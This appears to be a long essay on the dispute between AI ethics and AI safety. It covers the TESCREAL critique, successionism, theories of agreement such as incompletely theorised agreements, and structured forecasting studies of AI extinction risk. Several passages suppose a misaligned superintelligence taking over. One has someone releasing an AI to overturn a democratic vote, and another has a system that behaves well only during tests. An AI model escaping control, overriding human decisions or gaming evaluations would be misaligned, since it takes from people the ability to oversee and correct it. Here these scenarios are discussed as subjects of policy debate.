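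In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, applied this kind of thinking to AI safety itself. In a *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", they argued that the field's mainly technical agenda could not address critical questions about advanced AI. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Even if engineers built a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted, a handful of executives would then have enormous power that nobody voted to give them.

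Some of those executives see the problem. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, also object to how much attention superintelligence gets. They take long-term risks seriously, but they criticise both the people who expect superintelligence to save humanity and those who expect it to end humanity. According to AlgorithmWatch, both groups "fail to address the real questions of responsibility".

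But justice is also a reason to act against catastrophe. If a company builds a system with a real chance of killing everyone, it arguably wrongs the people it endangers, even if the system never kills them. They did not agree to the risk, and most of them will get little of the profit. Under many rights-based theories, nobody may risk another person's life without consent, even if the odds are good. A defender of rights could therefore reject a 1% chance of extinction in return for curing most diseases, while a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, might accept it.

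A ban on every risk imposed without consent would go too far, because it would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Rights theorists therefore tend to allow risks that are small, or that people impose on one another for a shared benefit under rules they had some say in. Frontier AI development does badly on shared benefit and public say, and whether its risk is small depends on the forecast. Ord's figures imply that an American is about six times as likely to be killed by AI as by a car in the next decade, while the sceptics' figure implies about a sixth as likely.

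Some moral theories do not add up harms to different people. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, for instance, compares people's complaints one at a time. People who will never exist have no complaint, however many of them there might have been, so a contractualist has no reason to accept the first premise's ranking. Every living person could still complain about a serious risk of death. Ord's figures imply a one-in-170 chance of being killed by AI within ten years. That is arguably grounds for a stronger complaint than losing a job, though it may be grounds for a weaker one than having already been imprisoned because of a faulty system.

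So the two ways of thinking are compatible on whether to prevent a catastrophe, but they differ on how. If building a dangerous system wrongs everyone, the obvious remedies are to forbid it or put it under public control. Paying for safety research inside the company building it looks much less attractive, even if a maximiser calculates that this would reduce the risk most. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines the two concerns by asking why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the future when AI risks many kinds of catastrophe.

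They also differ about the duty to repair harm, which the allocation formula left out. Someone concerned with justice thinks a government has a duty to repair the harm its own algorithms have done to people, and that an emergency may delay this duty but can't cancel it. Someone who only maximises expected good thinks the government should repair the harm only where doing so has good effects.

### Premise 3: the safety movement's ideal comes from eugenics

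Timnit Gebru has long regarded AI safety as part of the problem. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, was driving a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'"

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the charge in the paper "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The central one is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word in the 1950s. Gebru and Torres argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence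 (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, grew out of these movements, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes came with it. In their view, the promise of "safe" AGI helps companies escape accountability.

The paper also makes an argument that does not rely on history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job by checking how well it does that job, but they have no comparable test for a system meant to do everything. Someone who fears an AI takeover could accept this argument too.

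Torres took the historical argument further in a series that began in September 2026. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, calls the field's original aims "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that Nick Bostrom and others wanted a future in which humans become a new "posthuman" species and vast numbers of digital people live in computer simulations across the universe, but realised that the technology needed for this could also destroy humanity. The computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000 that the world should give up such technologies, but for Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that would have meant giving up the utopia. So they set out to make superintelligence safe, and on Torres's reading an "aligned" AI means one that brings the utopia about.

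Much of this argument depends on the definition of "existential catastrophe". Shulman and Thornley, following Ord, define it as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Torres takes that "potential" to be the posthuman utopia, so failing to build the technology would also count as a catastrophe. This is a fair reading of some early writing, but it doesn't fit everyone who now uses the term, and it plainly doesn't fit people whose only concern is not being killed.

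Wanting posthumans to exist does not by itself mean wanting humans to go extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary people live side by side, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans take over. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible, because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. That prediction may well be right, but someone who hopes for coexistence may be naive about what would happen without wanting humans to die out.

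The prediction also closely resembles what AI safety researchers say about a misaligned superintelligence, which is that a far more capable being would have little reason to leave resources to humans. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree about which future would be good, but both think ordinary humans would probably not survive alongside much more powerful beings. This shared factual belief gives them both a reason to oppose building such beings now.

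### When an origin counts against a view

The claim about origins is at least partly true. Torres was an active member of these movements from 2009 to 2019 and describes in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) what they believed at the time. Häggström, a critic of the TESCREAL paper, also concedes some of its sociological claims. The heads of the three leading AI companies all professed concern for safety while racing to develop AI. For years, people in AI safety hardly dared to suggest slowing AI down because they feared looking like Luddites.

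He rejects Gebru and Torres's use of the history as "grievance archaeology". In his account, Torres argues that even safety advocates who want a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will join the race once they think alignment is solved. He also accuses the paper of quoting Geoffrey Hinton's statement that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias, but leaving out his addition that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

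An idea's origin doesn't by itself make the idea false. An auditor checking hiring software for discrimination might use the chi-squared test, a standard way to tell whether a difference between groups is more than chance. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, published the test in 1900, but no one has to approve of him to check that it works.

A belief's origin can matter, for instance when people have no other reason to hold it. If everyone who feared AI had taken the fear on trust from a few transhumanists, discrediting the transhumanists would leave nothing to support it. But anyone can examine the premises of the case for the danger: machines could become better than humans at the skills needed to take power, this could happen fairly soon, and their goals might differ from ours. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers,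 mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some of them had presumably read Bostrom, so their answers are not wholly independent of him.

The origin of an idea also matters if an old assumption still affects its conclusions, which can be checked by removing the assumption. If "existential catastrophe" includes a future in which people live well but never become posthuman, a forecaster who counts that future will exaggerate the danger for everyone who would be content with it. Without that future, the chance that AI kills everybody remains, so there is still a case for testing frontier models, but the argument for hurrying to build superintelligence so as not to miss a posthuman utopia no longer holds.

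Origins can also be evidence about people one has to trust. Huxley's beliefs in 1957 are almost no evidence about an AI safety researcher in 2026. The researcher's own writing from ten years ago is better evidence, and how they now use money or power is better still.

Replies to the TESCREAL argument often miss Torres's charge, which is that the warnings are old and sincere and come from people with a disturbing idea of a good future. Alexander, responding to the suggestion that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share price or capture their regulators, points out that company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns "go back decades", so they can't be a corporate stunt. These are good replies to the charge of profit-seeking,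 but they don't answer Torres, who already accepts that the warnings are old and sincere.

Häggström has a genealogical argument of his own. He finds that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the existential risk is unreal, so he looks for psychological causes. He suggests that many of them see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He labels this speculation. His argument has the same weakness as the one he is attacking, since people can be right about a risk for bad reasons.

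### Should humans survive if AIs would be happier?

Some of the sharpest recent attacks on the movement's values have come from people who themselves fear an AI catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, and he argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that utilitarians inside AI companies endanger humanity.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, which holds that the right action produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel, whatever their species. If AIs became able to feel, they might get far more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, and their owners could copy them in enormous numbers. Giving them all the resources would then maximise wellbeing, even if people got nothing. Hendrycks thinks AI could become a real "utility monster", an imaginary creature that turns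 resources into pleasure better than anyone else can. Philosophers have long used this example to argue against utilitarianism.

Hendrycks quotes a paper by Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote the cost-benefit argument from present citizens' lives, and Bostrom. They say a world full of such digital beings would contain much more wellbeing than "life as we know it". They describe a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks finds this almost as alarming as giving the AIs everything, because nobody could control the outcome so exactly.

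Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He worries about a harder choice that would arise if voters decided to keep humans in control and limit what AIs may do. A utilitarian who believes AIs would govern better, and have better lives, might regard the vote as a terrible loss and release an AI able to overturn it. Hendrycks cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly.

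This is better evidence that the conclusion follows from the theory than that many people would act on it. Hendrycks takes his numbers from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Utilitarians also have strong reasons to fear a takeover, because an AI that escaped control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and it might be miserable or feel nothing. And a conclusion's unpopularity doesn't refute the principle behind it, since slave owners also found impartial arguments against slavery outrageous.

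Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory in which people care more about others the more closely they are connected to them. It gives humans a reason to keep themselves and their societies going. But many who put present harms first are asking rich countries to care more about people with whom they feel little connection, such as badly paid data workers in Kenya. Eigenism seems to give these people less weight, unless it counts buying someone's labour as a close tie.

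Some accelerationists reach the same conclusion as Hendrycks's utilitarians for a different reason. They think greater intelligence is the natural next stage of evolution, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, as saying that "we should not resist succession". In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

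Journalists call this view "successionism". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to resist it. Torres objects that the label covers only people who want AI to displace humans from outside, and leaves out those who want to turn themselves into digital posthumans. Torres thinks the result for everyone else would be the same.

### Is this division deeper than the one about timing?

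By the stipulation test, the dispute over whether AIs should replace humans is about values, because agreeing on the facts can produce it. A utilitarian and a humanist who assume that AIs feel nothing both regard human extinction as a disaster. If they agree instead that AIs feel more joy than humans ever could, they may want opposite things. A dispute about timing, by contrast, shrinks when people agree on the facts. If everyone accepted that an AI takeover was likely within three years, or impossible before 2100, many would change their priorities.

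*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of views about extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, including the suffering and deaths involved. On "further-loss" views, it is also bad because of what would never happen afterwards. On "pro-extinctionist" views, a world without humans would be better. People who hold either of the first two views can condemn an AI that kills all 8 billion people, although they disagree about how much worse this is than killing 7 billion. Neither group is likely to find common ground with people who welcome extinction.

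By this measure Hendrycks is closer to Torres, whom he cites, than to some of his colleagues in AI safety. Both want the human species to continue, and both distrust people who would trade it for something supposedly better. They differ over present harms and much else, but they could bargain over those differences, since a government can split its budget between audits and safety tests. There is no similar middle position on whether humanity survives. The 0.01% compromise tries to create one, and those who value human self-government have good reason to refuse it.

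However, this division is probably narrower than the one about timing. Few people openly defend replacement, and a legislator choosing between two bills may never meet someone who does. The division also has little effect on policy as long as nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, because even a committed utilitarian has reason to want safety tests. It would matter more if a company announced that it had solved alignment.

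There is also a dispute about money. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and calls on humanists to take the lead. The essay appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) observes that the flotation made a number of effective altruists and sympathisers on the company's staff very rich. Torres (2026), writing from outside the safety movement, had already warned in September, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, that billions of dollars would flow from the company into effective altruism.

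The ties are easy to document. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations, now works at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a major funder of AI safety work to the company, to help design the character of its AI model. Such ties are a reason to check what people say about their employer or their investments, but we can't infer from them which way the bias runs. A shareholder gains if the public thinks the product is safe, and may also gain from rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This conflict of interest depends on what effective altruists own rather than on whether they are utilitarians, so selling their shares would remove it.

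The movement also has no single agenda. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a forum post addressed to its members, urges them to work on the welfare of AIs, the kind of work that worries Hendrycks. It also urges them to work on the concentration of human power, a problem that has troubled critics such as Meredith Whittaker for years.

### Which premises survive

The premise about future people holds only for strong longtermists. Their ranking is fixed in advance, and they can put present victims first only if helping them also protects the future. Someone who fears for people now alive can put catastrophe first without accepting that premise, but the argument then depends on how large the risk is and whether prevention works.

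The premise about justice still marks a difference in method, which affects who should control AI, what the state owes to people already harmed, and how to divide a fixed budget. But a defender of rights can also want to prevent a catastrophe, and the premise may give them a stronger objection to frontier development than a utilitarian has.

The premise about eugenics is not true of the whole safety movement. Some founders did hope for a posthuman future, and some people in the industry would accept the end of humanity to bring one about. Their values are incompatible with those of anyone who wants humans to continue, including most of their own colleagues as well as Gebru and Torres. The legislator's two advisers, one pressing for audits and the other for safety tests, would very likely agree with each other on this question.

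## Theories of agreement between people who keep different values

The legislator's two advisers can agree that humanity should survive and still want different bills. Some theories explain how people in that position can agree on what to do. According to others, arguing sometimes brings them no closer to agreement.

### Agreeing on a verdict without a theory

In an incompletely theorised agreement, people accept a result and a modest reason for it, but leave open the principle behind it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence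 linking small differences in punishment to differences in crime. So the commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

The commission faced a value disagreement about what criminals deserve and a gap in the facts about deterrence, and it used past practice to get around both. AI regulators have something similar for hiring discrimination, which courts have dealt with for decades, but they have no past AI catastrophes to average. Sunstein also warns that the commission may have copied old ignorance and prejudice into its guidelines. An auditor who relied on past hiring decisions would run the same risk.

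People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave the details open. American legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving officials who took no part in the bargain to decide what the words meant. A law requiring "responsible AI" would work the same way. Sunstein is more interested in agreements on particular results, where everyone knows who has won.

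He thinks such agreements make losing easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Suppose the legislator chooses the auditing bill and says only that applicants deserve a check on software that affects their jobs. The adviser who wanted safety tests can accept that and try again next year, which he would find much harder if she had announced that extinction was a fantasy.

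Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have little time and no democratic mandate to impose a grand theory. He sees no such restriction on legislatures, and notes that large moral theories inspired the women's movement and the New Deal. Campaigners against algorithmic discrimination may likewise want the public to accept their principle, so a bill that avoids stating it may disappoint them.

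### The application to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorised agreements to bring together people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They think the method suits urgent problems over which disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

Stix and Maas list epistemic, normative and pragmatic sources of disagreement. The epistemic sources include how much uncertainty people will tolerate before acting and what they count as evidence. When a present-day system fails unexpectedly, for example, one researcher may see a small preview of a future catastrophe, while another thinks the comparison is unwarranted. Stix and Maas consider the pragmatic sources the most important. These concern how long the effects of today's harms will last and whether policies written now can influence systems built much later. The pragmatic disagreements are factual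 by the stipulation test, but how much uncertainty to tolerate is partly a question of value.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two groups could back the same policies:

- Norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people worry about criminals and the abuse of vulnerable groups, others about the open development of very advanced systems.
- International regulation of military AI, on which activists with both outlooks had already worked together for years.
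- Measures against AI-enabled disinformation, which damages public debate now and could leave a society less able to handle later dangers.
- Limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and do. One group fears surveillance and manipulation by companies, and the other fears that some future generation could use such tools to fix its own values permanently.

They also propose joint research, for instance on whether companies correct biased products after someone names them publicly, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. The two groups' aims already overlap in these areas, so the list is little help to a legislator who has to choose between an auditing bill and a testing bill.

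Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that unity is useful. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, on this account, missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences stuck to concrete policy goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The scientists who opposed missile defences also had an advantage that the AI groups lack, because they had come together to oppose one particular weapon.

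Stix and Maas warn that an agreement of this kind may be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and that it can break down when a new question comes up. It is also a stopgap, and by settling early on policy X, the groups may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. If they draft it carelessly, they may agree only that developers "should ensure responsible AI development", which hides their differences without committing anyone to do anything. Stix and Maas also admit to assuming that AI policy is urgent, which some of the people they hope to reconcile would dispute.

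### Sharing a principle for different reasons

An agreement may also break down if each side joins only out of self-interest. The philosopher John Rawls called such a bargain a "mere modus vivendi" and thought it would last only while circumstances happened to favour it. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) hoped for a more stable agreement, in which people with opposing religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice on moral grounds. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics who find support for those principles in natural law and secular humanists who reach them by another route.

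Sunstein says he is interested in people who agree on a case but not on general principles, whereas Rawls is more interested in people who agree on principles but may still disagree about cases.

The difference affects how long support for a bill would last. An adviser who backs the auditing bill only because it trains frontier inspectors has no reason to support it once the government opens a separate school for them. He would still have a reason if both advisers believed that companies should not impose serious risks on people who have no say in the matter. A defender of rights could believe this because the people at risk have not consented, and a utilitarian because unaccountable companies tend to do more harm.

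That principle supports the auditing bill and the testing bill equally, so it doesn't establish which should come first. Rawls designed his theory for a country's basic institutions, not for dividing up a legislature's time. He also accepted that an overlapping consensus is sometimes impossible until people change some of their firmest beliefs.

Bargains may be more stable than he thought. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) challenges his view that people reasoning from their own interests cannot sustain cooperation. AI bills come up every year, and advisers who expect to need each other's support again have a reason to keep their word even when a particular deal turns out badly.

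### Deep disagreement and clashing frames

Fogelin (1985) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* that argument cannot resolve some disputes. Normal argument depends on many shared beliefs and on shared ways of settling differences. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because they both trust the record book. A disagreement is deep when the parties' most basic commitments clash and they have nothing comparable to consult.

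Fogelin's sign that a disagreement is deep is that it survives after both sides have corrected their mistakes and accepted the same facts. Heat or stubbornness is not enough, since one person may just be pig-headed. His example is racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas help some individuals who have suffered no discrimination and burden others who have not benefited from it. Supporters reply that one group has wronged another and owes it redress. Both sides can accept all the history and statistics, because they differ over whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. The same question could divide people over what a company owes women if an audit finds that its software has been marking them down.

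Fogelin did not think deep disagreements were common, and other philosophers doubt that they are as hopeless as he believed. Lugg (1986) replied in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* that there was "no cause for alarm". Larry Wright separates Fogelin's claim that argument cannot settle some disputes from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. Experience sometimes changes people's minds when argument has failed. Richard Feldman (2005) holds in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that even deep disagreements can have a rational resolution. One possible resolution is for both parties to suspend judgement, though a legislator would still have to vote.

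Martin Rein and Donald Schön reached a similarly pessimistic view by studying long-running policy disputes, such as those over welfare and nuclear arms. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (1991), they argue that people understand such issues through frames, which combine facts, values, theories and interests. People with different frames "also disagree about the nature of their disagreements". Elections or bargaining may settle a dispute for a while, but it tends to return in a new form.

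If they are right, the stipulation test is harder to use than it looks, because it requires people to separate their facts from their values. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* concludes that AI safety treats alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice. These may be two such frames. If hiring software rejects women because the employer wants it to, the employer has control of the software, but the result is seriously unjust. More data about the software's accuracy would not settle which of these problems is the one to solve.

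Even so, Rein and Schön later hoped that people could examine their own frames through open deliberation, as Rein describes in *Primary and secondary reframing*. According to Blackwell's synopsis of their book *Frame Reflection*, people who have to design and run a programme can sometimes resolve disputes that seem insoluble in the abstract. Sunstein similarly thinks people agree more easily about particulars.

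### What would show that the AI dispute is deep

Four findings would support the pessimists:

- Opponents accept the same figures for the harms and the remedies, and still back different bills.
- They cannot name any evidence that would change their minds, or each rejects the other's way of gathering it.
- They disagree about what the dispute is about.
- Their opinions come as a package, so that anyone who knows their view on one question can predict the rest.

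There is good evidence that the two camps disagree about what the dispute is about. Häggström treats the reality of existential risk as a core issue, while Gebru and Torres are at least as concerned with who is building AI and what future they want. But the evidence suggests that each camp's opinions don't come as a package, since Bristow and colleagues found that on many questions a person's camp is a poor guide to their opinion.

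*Why They Disagree* also counts against a clash of basic values. It compares optimists and pessimists from a popular podcast, who differ mainly over causes and forecasts, about jobs and human relationships as well as existential risk. But a factual disagreement can be deep too. Fogelin says that deep disagreements can come from conflicting systems of belief as well as from conflicting preferences. One adviser might trust theoretical arguments about systems that do not exist yet, while another trusts only methods with a record of success. They would disagree about a matter of fact, but they would have no agreed way to settle it, as baseball fans can by checking a record book. If the dispute over AI priorities is deep, it may well be because the two sides trust different kinds of evidence.

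### What each peace proposal would cost

Writers who want to end the quarrel have made several proposals besides Stix and Maas's.

Baum wants "societalists", who put society's benefit first, to unite against "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake. The societalists would promote concern for society among AI researchers, do technical work that makes any system safer, and build up government expertise. Baum says these activities "require no compromise or other sacrifice", but he advises emphasising near-term AI in practice because researchers and policymakers care more about it.

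Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the divide between the two groups a mistake and argue that each can use the other's work. They say people worried about the long term should study current policies, because these may shape later outcomes, and people worried about the short term could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

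In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended ordinary risk management for AI. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and prepare for changes that could end its business. Regulators would similarly place each AI risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then respond in proportion. They could tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

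In the 2026 book chapter version of his essay, Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to unite against accelerationists, but he notes that other alliances are possible. In a 2023 public debate, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Torres instead sees safety advocates and accelerationists as natural allies because they share intellectual roots.

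| Proposal | What people who put present harms first give up | What people who put catastrophe first give up |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | Arguing that long-term AI deserves no attention | Giving their own main concern top billing |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Ignoring forecasts of advanced AI | Ignoring today's policy disputes |
| Stix and Maas | Insisting that allies share their reasons | Insisting that allies share their reasons |
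| Sætra and Danaher | Refusing to assess extinction as one risk among others | Any guarantee that regulators will act on it |
| Häggström | The distraction claim | Longtermist arguments in public, and any alliance with accelerationists |

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's proposal is the easiest to adopt but probably settles the least, because two groups can learn from each other and still compete for the same grant. Baum's dividing line no longer fits the field well, because companies now build frontier AI largely for profit, and neither of his new factions is defined by that motive.

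Sætra and Danaher recast the dispute as one about where each risk belongs on a grid of likelihood and impact. Their illustration puts runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, but Paul Christiano, who thinks takeover within three years is a serious possibility, would not accept "low". The grid also ranks discrimination and extinction on the same scale of impact, which people who believe in inviolable rights may reject. Sætra and Danaher expect critics who trace the fear of extinction to eugenics to refuse to join the discussion.

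Häggström's alliance requires both sides to give up the most, but it also gives them a common opponent. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them have the same problem, because the leading companies cannot control their systems. This is true, but a company with perfect control could still choose to discriminate, so the allies would also need to agree on who controls the systems.

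### Dividing the money

Any of these agreements could break down over a budget. Suppose the advisers agree to create an Office for Responsible AI with $10 million a year. Its director then has to hire either discrimination auditors or testers of frontier models, and the advisers are again arguing about which harms to put first.

Stix and Maas answer that agreements should name definite policies, such as a certification scheme with specified tests. The advisers could go further and write the budget into the law, with $7 million for audits and $3 million for frontier testing. They could also make use of their factual disagreement by having the law move another $3 million from audits to testing if an official inquiry blames an AI system for more than 100 deaths within two years. An adviser who thinks the chance of this is 10% expects audits to lose $300,000 on average. One who thinks it is 80%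 expects testing to gain $2.4 million, so each may consider the clause a good deal.

This works only if both would accept the result of the inquiry, and people in a deep disagreement might refuse to. It also requires something that can be divided, and the legislator cannot write seven-tenths of one bill and three-tenths of another unless she combines them.

### Who sets the terms

Another objection is that the better-funded side will decide what "common ground" means. Most of the proposals for reconciliation come at least partly from people concerned with catastrophe. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he wrote his paper, and Maas was a researcher there. Häggström belongs mostly to the safety side.

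Baum also expects that some researchers who start to care about AI's near-term effects will go on to care about future generations. He calls this a win for everyone, but someone who puts present harms first could reasonably see it as recruitment. If safety donors paid for the joint conferences and fellowships, they could also steer people towards the shared problems the donors cared about most.

The best reply is that an incompletely theorised agreement commits people only to one measure. Campaigners against biased software can support one bill with a safety group and oppose the next without giving up any of their principles. But they can leave the alliance only if they have their own money. A fair alliance would therefore need public funding or separate budgets, and an equal say for both groups over its agenda. Häggström would add that AI companies are far richer than either group, which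 gives the weaker partner a reason to join, but not to accept any terms it is offered.

### Disagreement worth keeping

The last objection is that even a fair agreement might require people to give up too much. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics with enough discussion. They are writing about how AI systems should behave, but the point also applies to the people who govern AI. If moral diversity is permanent, a movement that appears unanimous has probably suppressed some dissent.

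Rival groups also catch each other's mistakes. People in AI ethics have good reason to ask who would control a "safe" superintelligence, and people in AI safety have good reason to ask whether an audit designed for today's software would detect a system that behaves well only during tests. If the two groups were allies and avoided criticising each other, they might not ask these questions.

Stix and Maas agree that diversity is generally good for a research field and do not want the communities to merge. But they also want the communities to present a united front and avoid public quarrels, and this could discourage useful criticism. Judges who agree on a verdict for different reasons can write separate opinions, so everyone can read where they differ. The two advisers could likewise recommend one bill in two memos. The legislator could then also see which new facts might lead one adviser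 to withdraw support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour a related approach for researchers, which they call "critical bridging".

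## Structured debates and joint forecasts between opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice gathered people who disagree about AI catastrophe, asked them to share their best arguments, and recorded whether their forecasts changed. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, explains the motive in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people debating policy assume that these risks are big enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the figure they are starting from.

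### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group moved the other much, even though participants discussed their reasons for months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

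Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

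Critics offered the simpler explanation that the participants had not engaged with each other enough. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested the critics' explanation in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. (A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.)

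The organisers recruited nine superforecasters and two domain experts as the sceptics. All 11 had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study.

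The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity went extinct, or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition doesn't include lost "potential", so it avoids Torres's complaint that some forecasters count a future without posthumans as a catastrophe.

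Before the discussions began, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

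The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking more interest in AI than these three had expected. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

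Forecasts varied within each group, which the medians don't show. By the end, the most worried sceptic's forecast (2%) was almost the same as that of the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). Because the organisers had chosen the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

### Did they understand each other?

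Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap, including the critics' suggestion that the sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and that concerned people think nobody knows how to align an advanced AI.

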